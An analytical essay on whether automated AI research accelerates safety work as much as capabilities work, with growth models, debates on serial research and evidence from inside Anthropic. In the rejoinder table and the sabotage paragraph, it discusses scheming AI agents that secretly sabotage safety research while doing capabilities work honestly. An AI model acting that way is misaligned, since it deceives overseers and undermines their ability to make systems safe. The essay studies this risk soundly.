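# The symmetry objection: that more capable AI also makes a better safety researcher

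## What the dispute is about

Some researchers expect that once AI systems carry out AI research themselves, they will speed up work on making AI more powerful far more than work on making it safe, so safety will fall behind. The symmetry objection is that a more capable AI researcher is also a more capable safety researcher. If automation speeds up both kinds of work equally, the speed-up alone cannot explain a gap between them. The explanation has to be how companies divide the work or how well anyone can check the results.

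AI companies already use their own models to do part of their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026. Simon Lermen's *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) cites a prediction by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of a fully automated research system by 2028. It also cites an interview study in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

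### Automated researchers and compounding

An automated researcher is an AI system that does research tasks human AI researchers would otherwise do. For example, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude the problem with little instruction. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. It took about two hours to do what the company counts as two to three days of work.

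Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. A team that gets a chatbot to complete a tax return it used to get wrong is doing capabilities research. Safety research makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and alignment research is the part of it that aims to make them do what people intend. A team that finds out why an email assistant obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's message, and trains it to ignore them, is doing safety research. Much work falls between the two. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, calls the boundary blurry and places it roughly between getting what you can measure and getting what you want.

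Compounding means that better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. A machine shop compounds when it uses its lathe to cut parts for a better lathe, then uses the better lathe to build the next one. Anthropic calls the extreme case recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, but compounding requires much less autonomy. The company argues that even if Claude never learns to judge which problems deserve attention, each human researcher can steer far more work than before, and the acceleration still compounds.

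### The compounding argument

Lermen's preprint of June 2026 supplies the premises in a usable form. He describes several dangers of automated AI research, and two of them matter here: "self-amplification" and "asymmetric speedup". Put together, they give this argument:

1. Automated AI research most directly improves the ability of AI systems to do AI research.
2. The more of that ability the systems have, the faster they improve it.
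3. Automation speeds up capabilities research more than it speeds up safety research.
4. Therefore safety falls further and further behind capabilities as automation proceeds.

Premises 1 and 2 describe self-amplification. Lermen contrasts it with the progress of recent years, when computing power grew exponentially but human researchers did not become smarter or faster. Once AI systems do the research, the rate of improvement depends on how capable they already are. He expresses this as a one-line equation whose solution is exponential growth, assuming that research overcomes obstacles such as slow experiments and limited hardware.

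The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records disagreement among experts over how much automation will speed up AI research. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Their estimate rose to 18% in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. That is a substantial probability, but it leaves compounding progress far from certain.

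Premise 3, asymmetric speedup, has separate support. Lermen points out that capabilities research has clean scores to optimize, which alignment research mostly lacks. He adds that alignment research has to answer conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

The two claims, self-amplification and asymmetric speedup, are independent. If automated researchers sped up capabilities research tenfold and safety research threefold, safety would lag because of the asymmetry, even if their ability then stopped growing. Self-amplification alone would make progress very fast, as each gain in ability led to further gains, but if every gain sped up both kinds of research equally, the ratio of safety results to capability results would stay the same.

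Lermen distinguishes the claims, both in the preprint and in the summary of his talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026), but they are easy to conflate. In its simplest form, the compounding argument is that capability gains speed up further research and safety gains do not, so safety must fall behind. This goes from premises 1 and 2 to the conclusion without premise 3.

Suppose the machine shop also uses its lathe to cut safety guards. The plain argument is right that a better guard does not make the lathe cut faster. But a better lathe cuts guards faster, as well as lathe parts. In the same way, one kind of work can benefit from a gain in research ability that another kind produced.

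(Some work also disputes that safety gains never feed back. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system that applies a bounded loop of self-improvement to safety, with a fixed test for every update. The symmetry objection does not depend on such loops, since it needs only that safety research benefits from gains made elsewhere.)

### The symmetry objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early and clear statement of the objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a list of replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk. As Christiano reads him, Yudkowsky expects AI systems to improve themselves extremely fast before they can make superhuman contributions to other fields, including alignment research. Christiano considers that order of events mostly unjustified. He expects AI systems to get better at research gradually, making small contributions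 by generating ideas, spotting problems and proposing changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he argues, they can also greatly accelerate alignment research. He concludes that arguments from fast self-improvement to a lethal outcome are wrong, "since AI is accelerating the timetable for both alignment and capabilities".

Christiano gave the point a few sentences. Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

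1. The same AI system can do both capabilities research and safety research.
2. A gain in the system's research ability raises its output in both by the same factor.
3. So long as the division of labor and compute stays fixed, the ratio of safety output to capabilities output therefore stays fixed too, however fast ability grows.
4. A widening gap must therefore come from allocation, meaning a change in that division, or from verification, meaning the work of finding out whether a result is correct and does what it claims.

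Premise 1 has wide support. Joe Carlsmith (2025) writes in *AI for AI safety* that AI labor can play a role similar to human labor in many domains and could in the limit replace it altogether, which makes any safety task people now do a candidate for automation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats automated researchers as usable for either capabilities or safety research. Anthropic has given Claude models both kinds of work, asking them to speed up the code that trains a small AI model and to investigate whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open question in safety.

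Premise 2 is much easier to challenge. Christiano wrote that AI accelerates both timetables, but the objection requires that it accelerate them equally. If capabilities research speeds up tenfold and safety research threefold, AI has accelerated both, but safety still falls behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) states that automation could accelerate both kinds of research, but that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

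Steps 3 and 4 are inferences, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a company runs 100 automated researchers, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities, and a new model makes each of them ten times as productive. The company now has the output of 200 of the old researchers on safety and 800 on capabilities, so the ratio is still one to four. If safety's share of the useful results has nonetheless dropped, either the company has moved researchers to capabilities or a larger part of the safety output has turned out to be unreliable. The second case concerns the usable yield, which is the share of research output that survives verification and that people can rely on. Premise 2 concerns output before anyone has checked it.

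### Which premise each rejoinder disputes

Carlsmith lists several objections to the plan of using AI labor for safety, and divides them into fundamental and practical ones. The table instead sorts them by the step in the symmetry objection that each would overturn, and adds two more rejoinders, from Lermen and from the note for the UK AI Security Institute.

| Rejoinder | Content | Step in dispute |
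|---|---|---|
| Dangerous rogue options (Carlsmith) | AI systems able to help meaningfully with safety could also disempower humanity, so people would need substantial alignment before using them | Premise 1: one system for both jobs |
| Uneven capability arrival (Carlsmith) | The skills for safety work arrive much later than the skills for capabilities research | Premise 2: equal factor |
| Differential sabotage (Carlsmith) | Power-seeking AI systems spoil safety work and do other work properly | Premise 2: equal factor |
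| Open conceptual questions (Lermen) | Alignment research has to settle questions that capabilities research never meets | Premise 2: equal factor |
| Evaluation failures (Carlsmith); missing safe feedback (*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*) | People cannot tell well enough, or cannot safely test, whether safety work is good | None: a gap from verification |
| Inadequate investment (Carlsmith) | Companies and institutions give safety too few resources | None: a gap from allocation |
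| Inadequate time (Carlsmith) | Too little time remains before the growth of capabilities ends in catastrophe | None: safety work can be too late at any ratio |

The question of serial work would belong with the disputes over premise 2. Serial work has steps that must be done one after another, so adding researchers does not shorten it. If safety research contains more serial work than capabilities research does, the same gain in ability advances safety research less.

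Lermen's case for asymmetric speedup has two parts. His point about conceptual questions contradicts the equal factor, but his point about metrics mostly does not, because a shortage of good tests is a verification problem, which defenders of the objection already accept as a possible source of a gap. They can therefore agree with much of what Lermen writes about alignment research and still deny that compounding causes the gap.

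That defense may not help much in practice. The note for the UK AI Security Institute raises the possibility that the most direct test of alignment research would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the method, which nobody can safely do. If no safer test comes close enough to the real thing, the gap comes from verification, as the objection allows, but may still be impossible to close.

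Sabotage bears on plans that companies and researchers already discuss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a typical one. A series of AI agents grows more capable, and many copies of each agent work with human researchers on aligning the next. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). The hope is that each agent can do the research needed to align its successor, as long as the gap in capability between them stays small. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming. A scheming agent might be just as able at both capabilities research and safety research but do only the capabilities research honestly, in which case a rise in ability would not bring an equal rise in safety output.

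### What the objection leaves open

Someone can accept every step of the symmetry objection and still expect safety to fail. Christiano himself grants that AI help does not make the problem go away, and asks why AI systems should solve alignment if humans do not. A constant ratio does not guarantee success, because nobody knows how much safety work each new level of capability will require. According to the note for the UK AI Security Institute, there is no objective way to match units of progress in one field with units in the other, and success depends on whether researchers solve alignment for a given level of capability before systems reach it. In the example above, safety research at a fifth of the total might be more than enough or far too little.

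Even people who expect the timing to be symmetric can find the prospect alarming. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* predicts that AI systems will become helpful for alignment research at around the same time as they get better at capabilities research, but still calls worlds that depend on automated alignment progress "fundamentally scary". It expects superintelligence to be only years or months away by the time AI can speed up alignment research more than threefold.

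The objection also doesn't imply that companies divide their research sensibly today. It makes that division more important, because allocation is one of the two causes it gives for a gap. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* criticised AI companies in July 2025 for having no detailed, publicly auditable plans for their future automated researchers, even though the incentives to use those researchers for capabilities would be extremely strong.

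The choice of remedy depends on who is right. If the objection holds, companies can close the gap by moving labor and compute to safety and by improving the checks on its results. If it fails, slower growth in capabilities may be the only way to close it. Carlsmith expects disaster if safety work can't use AI labor to a degree comparable to capabilities work and nobody restrains capabilities, at least if alignment proves relatively hard. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a passage in which Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development so that alignment research can keep up.

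## What a simple growth model shows about compounding

According to the symmetry objection, a fixed division of labor keeps the ratio of safety output to capabilities output fixed, however fast ability grows. A small mathematical model can test that claim, and Lermen supplies half of it. He writes C for the research ability of an automated researcher and assumes that it improves at a rate proportional to its current level:

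dC/dt = kC

The left side is the speed at which C rises, and the constant k sets the growth rate. The solution is exponential growth, C = C0·e^(kt), where C0 is the starting ability. If k is 0.7 per year, ability doubles about once a year.

Lermen's equation leaves out safety research. To put it in, let S be the total safety progress so far, and let the same automated researchers produce it at a rate that is also proportional to their ability:

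dS/dt = mC

C appears on the right side of both equations because a better researcher gets more done in either field. S isn't on the right side of either one, so the central premise of the compounding argument, that capability gains speed up research and safety gains do not, is built into the model.

### Safety at a given level of capability

Dividing the safety equation by the capabilities equation shows how much S rises for each unit that C rises:

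dS/dC = mC / kC = m/k

C cancels, and time has dropped out. Every unit of capability arrives with the same amount of safety progress, whether the unit takes a year or an afternoon. Adding up these amounts from the start, where safety progress is S0, gives:

S = S0 + (m/k)(C − C0)

The safety level at each capability level depends only on the starting values and m/k. If compounding is faster, the researchers reach a given capability level sooner, but with the same amount of safety progress.

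Each constant is the product of a labor share and a usable yield:

k = (share of labor on capabilities) × (usable yield of capabilities research)

m = (share of labor on safety) × (usable yield of safety research)

The shares represent allocation and the yields represent verification, the two possible sources of a gap under the symmetry objection. If all researchers become more productive, k and m rise by the same factor, so m/k does not change.

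This example uses made-up numbers, not estimates for a real company. A company starts at C = 1 and S = 0. It puts 0.9 of its research labor into capabilities and 0.1 into safety. The usable share of the output is 0.8 for capabilities and 0.4 for safety. That makes k = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and m = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The table compares this base case with four variations.

| Case (all inputs fictitious) | k | m | m/k | Time until C = 100 | S at C = 100 |
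|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Twice the research productivity | 1.44 | 0.08 | 0.056 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Safety share of 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| Safety yield of 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.111 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| Safety share of 0.2 and safety yield of 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 7.2 | 24.8 |

Doubling research productivity halves the time until C = 100, from 6.4 units to 3.2, but S is 5.5 at that point in both cases. If compounding alone caused safety to fall behind, the faster company would have a lower S when it reached C = 100.

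Doubling the safety share more than doubles the ratio, because the extra labor comes out of capabilities research. That shift also means it takes about an eighth longer to reach C = 100. Doubling the safety yield exactly doubles the ratio and does not delay C = 100. A company that did both would reach C = 100 with four and a half times as much safety progress as in the base case.

### When ability helps one field more than the other

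So far the model has assumed what critics of the objection dispute, namely that a gain in ability raises output in both fields by the same factor. To drop that assumption, let safety output grow with ability to the power a, and capabilities output with ability to the power b:

dC/dt = kC^b

dS/dt = mC^a

A tenfold gain in ability now multiplies capabilities output by 10^b and safety output by 10^a. Division gives:

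dS/dC = (m/k)·C^(a−b)

C still cancels for any equal values of a and b. If both are 2, capability grows much faster than exponentially. In the base case it reaches 100 after 1.4 units of time and becomes infinite almost immediately afterwards. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this an intelligence explosion. S at C = 100 is still 5.5, because an explosion that speeds up both fields equally doesn't change the ratio.

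If a = 0.5 and b = 1, a hundredfold gain in ability multiplies capabilities output by 100 but safety output by only 10. The ratio of safety to capabilities output falls tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.0056, and S at C = 100 is 1.0 instead of 5.5. If the exponents are swapped, the ratio rises tenfold and S reaches 37. Compounding now matters because growth in ability changes the ratio even though the company has moved no labor and its checks are as good as before.

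Safety research can speed up enormously and still fall further behind capabilities. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, safety progress also grows exponentially in the long run, but at half the rate of capabilities. A company could truthfully report that its safety research was accelerating while safety progress per unit of new capability shrank every month. If b exceeds a by more than 1, total safety progress never passes a fixed limit, no matter how capable the systems become.

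The plain compounding argument is correct when a = 0, meaning that safety output doesn't rise with ability, for example because people do all the safety work without AI help. In the base case, S is then only 0.26 when C reaches 100. If capabilities research becomes twice as productive while the people doing safety work do not, they have half the time before C reaches 100 and produce half as much. Luisa Rodriguez describes this kind of time pressure in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. In her description, each new model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to verify that it is safe before it helps build its successor.

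The dispute therefore depends on whether a is smaller than b, and the fact that capabilities research feeds back into itself does not show that it is. Critics need a separate reason, such as safety research having more steps that take a fixed time however able the researcher is, while defenders need a reason to think that the two exponents are at least close. Even a small difference can have a large effect if ability grows enough. With a = 0.9 and b = 1, a hundredfold gain in ability lowers the ratio by 37%, and a millionfold gain lowers it by 75%.

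### The problem of units

Progress in safety and capabilities has no common unit, so the figure of 0.056 means nothing by itself as a measure of how far safety lags. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* says that asking whether alignment research can go "as fast as" capabilities research is imprecise for the same reason.

The model's formula avoids the problem because it compares only safety levels, under two different policies, at C = 100. Halving the unit of S would double every figure in the last column of the table, but the company with the larger safety share would still be ahead by the same proportion. The safety level needed may itself rise with capability, so a constant ratio could be sufficient at C = 10 and insufficient at C = 100.

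(The note adds a complication that a smooth curve for S conceals. If capabilities jump quickly from one level to the next, success may be fairly discrete: researchers either have a working method for the next level or they do not.)

The exponents are more sensitive to the choice of units. In the original model, a and b are both 1. If a second analyst reports capability as the square of C, capabilities research still has an exponent of 1 on the new scale, but safety research has an exponent of 0.5. The analyst would conclude that safety falls behind by a factor of ten for every hundredfold gain, even though the researchers and their results have not changed.

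To avoid this, we can compare how long fixed pieces of work take. If a new system finishes a given capabilities project ten times as fast as the old one, does it also finish a given safety project ten times as fast? This comparison requires no scale for progress, and it directly addresses the symmetry objection's claim that AI speeds up both kinds of work by the same factor. The answer still depends on which projects we pick, and on someone being able to tell when the safety project is finished.

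### Feedback between fields of research

The model treats capabilities research as a single field whose progress speeds up its own further research. Safety research benefits from that progress but doesn't contribute to it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a growth model with a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others, while new ideas become harder to find.

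Two feedback loops counteract that growing difficulty. In the technological loop, advances in one sector speed up progress in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. The authors find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

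The result concerns the growth of the whole network, not the balance between safety and capabilities. It does formalize an assumption behind the symmetry objection, that discoveries in one field can make another more productive. But it gives no reason to expect every field to gain equally, since each link in the network has its own strength.

Cunningham and colleagues' model is closer to the present question. It separates narrow capabilities from broad ones. Narrow capabilities help to find better algorithms, so they are part of the feedback loop. Broad capabilities produce economic value and benefit from better algorithms, but don't help to find them. They play the same formal role as safety progress in the model above, though Cunningham and colleagues apply the idea to the economy, not to safety research.

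Whether the loop accelerates depends only on the narrow capabilities. Whether the broad capabilities accelerate with it also depends on how their response to better algorithms changes as the algorithms improve. If each 1% improvement in algorithms keeps raising broad capabilities by the same percentage, they accelerate too, but if that percentage shrinks, they may not. Cunningham and colleagues consider a shrinking response plausible, since a shortage of data could hold back practical abilities after AI systems had surpassed people at optimizing algorithms.

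They expect a narrow acceleration to favor tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as software, games and mathematics. They also admit that the clean division is a strong simplification and that narrow progress may eventually spill over into messier fields. Their model is compatible with both sides of the dispute over safety, because a field that contributes nothing to the loop can keep up with it or fall behind, depending on how strongly and steadily the field responds.

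### What it takes for the loop to sustain itself

How much this matters depends on how strong the compounding is. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, objected to Good's certainty and restated the issue as one of returns, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gets by reinvesting what it has.

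He illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission there led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, just above the value of 1 at which a chain reaction sustains itself, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It doubled that slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly calls the time needed to go once around AI's feedback loop a neglected parameter that plays a pivotal role in any intelligence explosion. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching infinity at a definite date.

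Cunningham and colleagues define the threshold precisely. They measure the strength of each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. For a power function, the elasticity is the exponent. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms, so they multiply the elasticities along that path. Existing algorithms also directly make new ones easier or harder to find, which adds another term to the total. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or computing power, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless those inputs keep growing.

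In a model with a single quantity, such as Lermen's, the total is the exponent b. His equation sets b = 1, which is exactly on the boundary. This assumption is convenient but unlikely to hold. The elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where technology feeds back on itself without help from AI.

To find out where AI research stands, Cunningham and colleagues combine three numbers.

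- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the logic: if algorithms have improved faster than the inputs behind them have grown, the returns are strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of innovation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, so the return is about 1.
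- The response of capability to better algorithms comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks in one score. Their estimate implies that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth about 4.5 points.
- The response of research effort to capability is the number for which they have almost no direct evidence. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be.

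The loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. At roughly this rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms, which adds 4.5 points, also doubles the research effort that goes into improving them.

To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, so the true value is probably lower still. It concludes that the loop did not sustain itself over this period but appears to be getting stronger.

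The margin is thin. The paper's table of evidence includes a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than calculated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research inputs now grow faster than the calculation assumes. If inputs grow faster while output grows at the same rate, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

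### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Steady exponential progress is not itself evidence of compounding. Lermen calculates that effective compute, the product of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, doubles about every 3.7 months, because computing power doubles every 7 months and algorithmic efficiency every 8. Both trends began long before AI systems did a substantial part of the research. A rise in the rate of progress that other inputs cannot explain would be better evidence.

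METR, an independent organization that assesses risks from AI, looked for such a rise at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Over 11 weeks, its team studied internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

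According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out how much depends on unreleased models. Someone who saw only the public ones could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

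Outsiders also have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio's skeptical commentary, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), notes that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Neither observation refutes the 80% estimate, but it deserves less weight than the measured rise in benchmark scores because its main support is secret.

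Even if the 1.9 is right, it does not show that the loop sustains itself. That would require acceleration with staff and computing power held constant, but Anthropic's computing power was still growing. METR ruled out only that this growth had sped up. The employees' own reports do not settle the matter either. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a doubling of research effort between two models meets the threshold only if the models are less than about five points apart on the index. Output per employee also tends to rise more than total research effort, because human labor is only one of the inputs.

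To assess the symmetry objection, one would also need a comparable result for safety. In the growth model, a company that advances 1.9 times as fast has a larger k. If m has grown by the same factor, safety progress at each capability level is unchanged, and if m has grown less, safety has lost ground. METR compares the company with its own past and describes the acceleration as about two years of earlier progress in one year. The comparable figure for safety would be the number of years of earlier safety progress made in that same year, which cannot be calculated from an index of general capability.

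Anthropic's own statements changed quickly. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports tests made before release, Anthropic wrote that the model did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI and was not close to replacing its research staff. In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz. In early November, the company stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

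According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI automation as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

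We don't yet know whether b is above 1. On an index where exponential progress looks like a straight line, a one-time increase in slope means a larger k, and only a slope that keeps increasing means b is above 1. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration can stop without warning. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress looks very fast while the cost of that process falls toward zero, but the total cost can never fall by more than half.

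## Steps that a more capable researcher cannot speed up

An AI system may think of an experiment in a minute and then wait three weeks for a model to finish training. A more capable researcher would have to wait just as long. If safety research contains more such steps than capabilities research, premise 2 of the symmetry objection is false.

In 2013 and 2014, long before AI systems did any research, several writers on AI risk debated whether safety would benefit if the world as a whole progressed faster. They were thinking of economic growth and smarter humans, but much of what they wrote also applies to automated researchers.

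### Whether a general speed-up is neutral

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, suggested that slower growth might improve the chances of friendly AI (FAI), his term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people. He saw the future as a race between friendly and unfriendly AI, and thought the most likely reason for friendly AI to lose was that safety research is serial. Researchers would need a theory of how an AI can improve itself without losing its goals, and each insight would depend on earlier ones. He argued that unfriendly AI is easier to assemble from many separate pieces, so its builders gain more from the additional people and computing power that growth supplies. He would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035, though he did not propose that anyone slow the economy on purpose.

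One commenter replied with an argument close to the symmetry objection. If a slower economy leaves the proportions of different kinds of work unchanged, the commenter wrote, it only delays whichever outcome is coming and does not improve the odds of friendly AI. Yudkowsky therefore has to explain why the same proportions of work would yield different proportions of progress, and his explanation is serial depth.

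Another commenter doubted that safety research was more serial than semiconductor research. They argued that semiconductor research was already so well funded that extra people could probably add little, while safety research was still so small that more people could help a great deal.

Christiano attacked the argument as a whole. He counted five claims in it:

- The future depends mainly on whether AI is friendly.
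- This will be decided soon, and relevant work has begun.
- Friendliness depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals.
- The main difficulty of that theory, compared with other AI work, is its serial depth.
- A 1% boost to the economy noticeably changes how parallel AI research is.

Christiano gave none of the five claims more than a one-half chance, and all five together less than 1%. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough conditions, even a moon landing that has already happened. He merged the third and fourth claims, dismissed the second as irrelevant and gave odds of at least two to one for each of the rest. Multiplied together, his odds come to 50% or more. Christiano replied that detailed stories about the future are improbable in advance, including the ones that later come true.

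Automation makes much of this dispute unnecessary because it affects AI research directly, so the argument no longer has to show that general economic growth does. The claim about serial depth remains, and Yudkowsky reduced the disagreement to whether friendly or unfriendly AI research is easier to do in parallel.

Christiano also argued in favor of growth. He reasoned that speeding up everything equally would be neutral, so the effect of growth depends on what it speeds up less. Growth speeds up most things people are trying to do, but it does not speed up aging or natural disasters, and it speeds up wars and accidents less than proportionally. A faster-growing world would therefore go through fewer wars before reaching a given level of technology.

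In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "universal accelerator" for something that would speed up literally everything. This would be the same as measuring time in different units, so it would not change the outcome. A real speed-up can change the outcome only if it affects some processes more than others.

Bostrom then considered what would happen if people became more intelligent. AI would arrive sooner, leaving less time to work out how to control it. But if the time is shorter only because people think faster, they can still make as much intellectual progress before AI arrives. This is the reasoning behind the symmetry objection, applied to human minds.

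He went further and tentatively suggested that intelligence might help safety more than it helps AI development. He expected trial and error to play a large role in building AI but a small one in controlling it, because nobody can practice an intelligence explosion. Solving the control problem would then depend more on extreme intellectual ability. He added that more intelligent societies would be more likely to see that the problem needs work.

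Bostrom and Yudkowsky both saw safety research as a field that depends on insight and has little use for experiments. They reached opposite conclusions because they imagined different speed-ups. Yudkowsky was thinking of a richer world with more researchers and hardware, while Bostrom was thinking of a world with better minds. An AI company can produce either effect, by running more copies of its current model or by training a more capable one.

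Bostrom thought that extra intelligence might only bring disaster sooner if a problem requires learning from experience, as when nations gradually learn to avoid war. Researchers now have capable models to experiment on, so trial and error plays a larger part in safety work than he expected. This weakens his reason for thinking that ability favors safety.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that accelerating all sectors equally makes it less likely that a catastrophe ever happens, even though faster technological development may raise the yearly risk in the short run. One reason is that society spends less time at each level of technology. The other is that richer societies are willing to give up more for safety.

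The first reason works best for dangers that build up over time, such as the yearly chance of a nuclear war. Bostrom calls these state risks. He contrasts them with step risks, which come from a single transition, and remarks that running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. If the main danger from AI lies in the transition to superintelligence, reaching it sooner does little to reduce that danger. The second reason requires people to put their new wealth into safety.

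### Fast researchers and numerous researchers

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, later gave a numerical example to make the case for serial work. Suppose it takes 1,000 person-years of research to align an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as broadly capable as a person. Of these, 900 consist of five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer guarantees failure, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

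Soares was criticizing colleagues who justified capabilities research by saying it advanced alignment even more. His example also shows a weakness in the growth model, which combines all safety progress into a single quantity S. Once the parallel work was complete, S would be at 90% of what is needed, but the remaining 10% would still take 25 years.

He considers theoretical work the most serial kind. He argues that Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry each required someone to withdraw for years and rethink the basic concepts. Sometimes a field advances only when a new generation has learned the old concepts well enough to replace them. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

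The figure of 25 years is invented, and the historical examples all involve human minds. Human generations turn over slowly because people take decades to train and then hold on to their ideas, whereas a company can train a new model in months. It is unclear whether a new model would move beyond the concepts in its training data.

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, had already questioned the link between growth and parallel work in her reply to Yudkowsky. She argued that if productivity rises and the population does not, each person does more work in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have had to do in parallel. In her view, each researcher also gets more done before being replaced by a newcomer who has to learn the field from the beginning.

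Her point applies to automated researchers only if they think faster than humans. Suppose ten insights each take a year of human thought, and each builds on the one before. A thousand copies of an AI that thinks at human speed would still need ten years, while one copy that thinks 30 times as fast would need four months.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presented five researchers at leading AI companies with a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human. This multiplies cognitive labor by 900 but shortens a single chain of thought only by a factor of 30. At that speed, one of Soares's 25-year pieces would take ten months if it consisted only of thinking.

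*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives a less favorable estimate. In its scenario, a company ahead of its competitors uses its lead to run many copies of its AI on alignment. If the AI can do the work safely, each month of lead is equivalent to 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months. Even with that much labor, 25 years of serial work would use up 20 months of lead.

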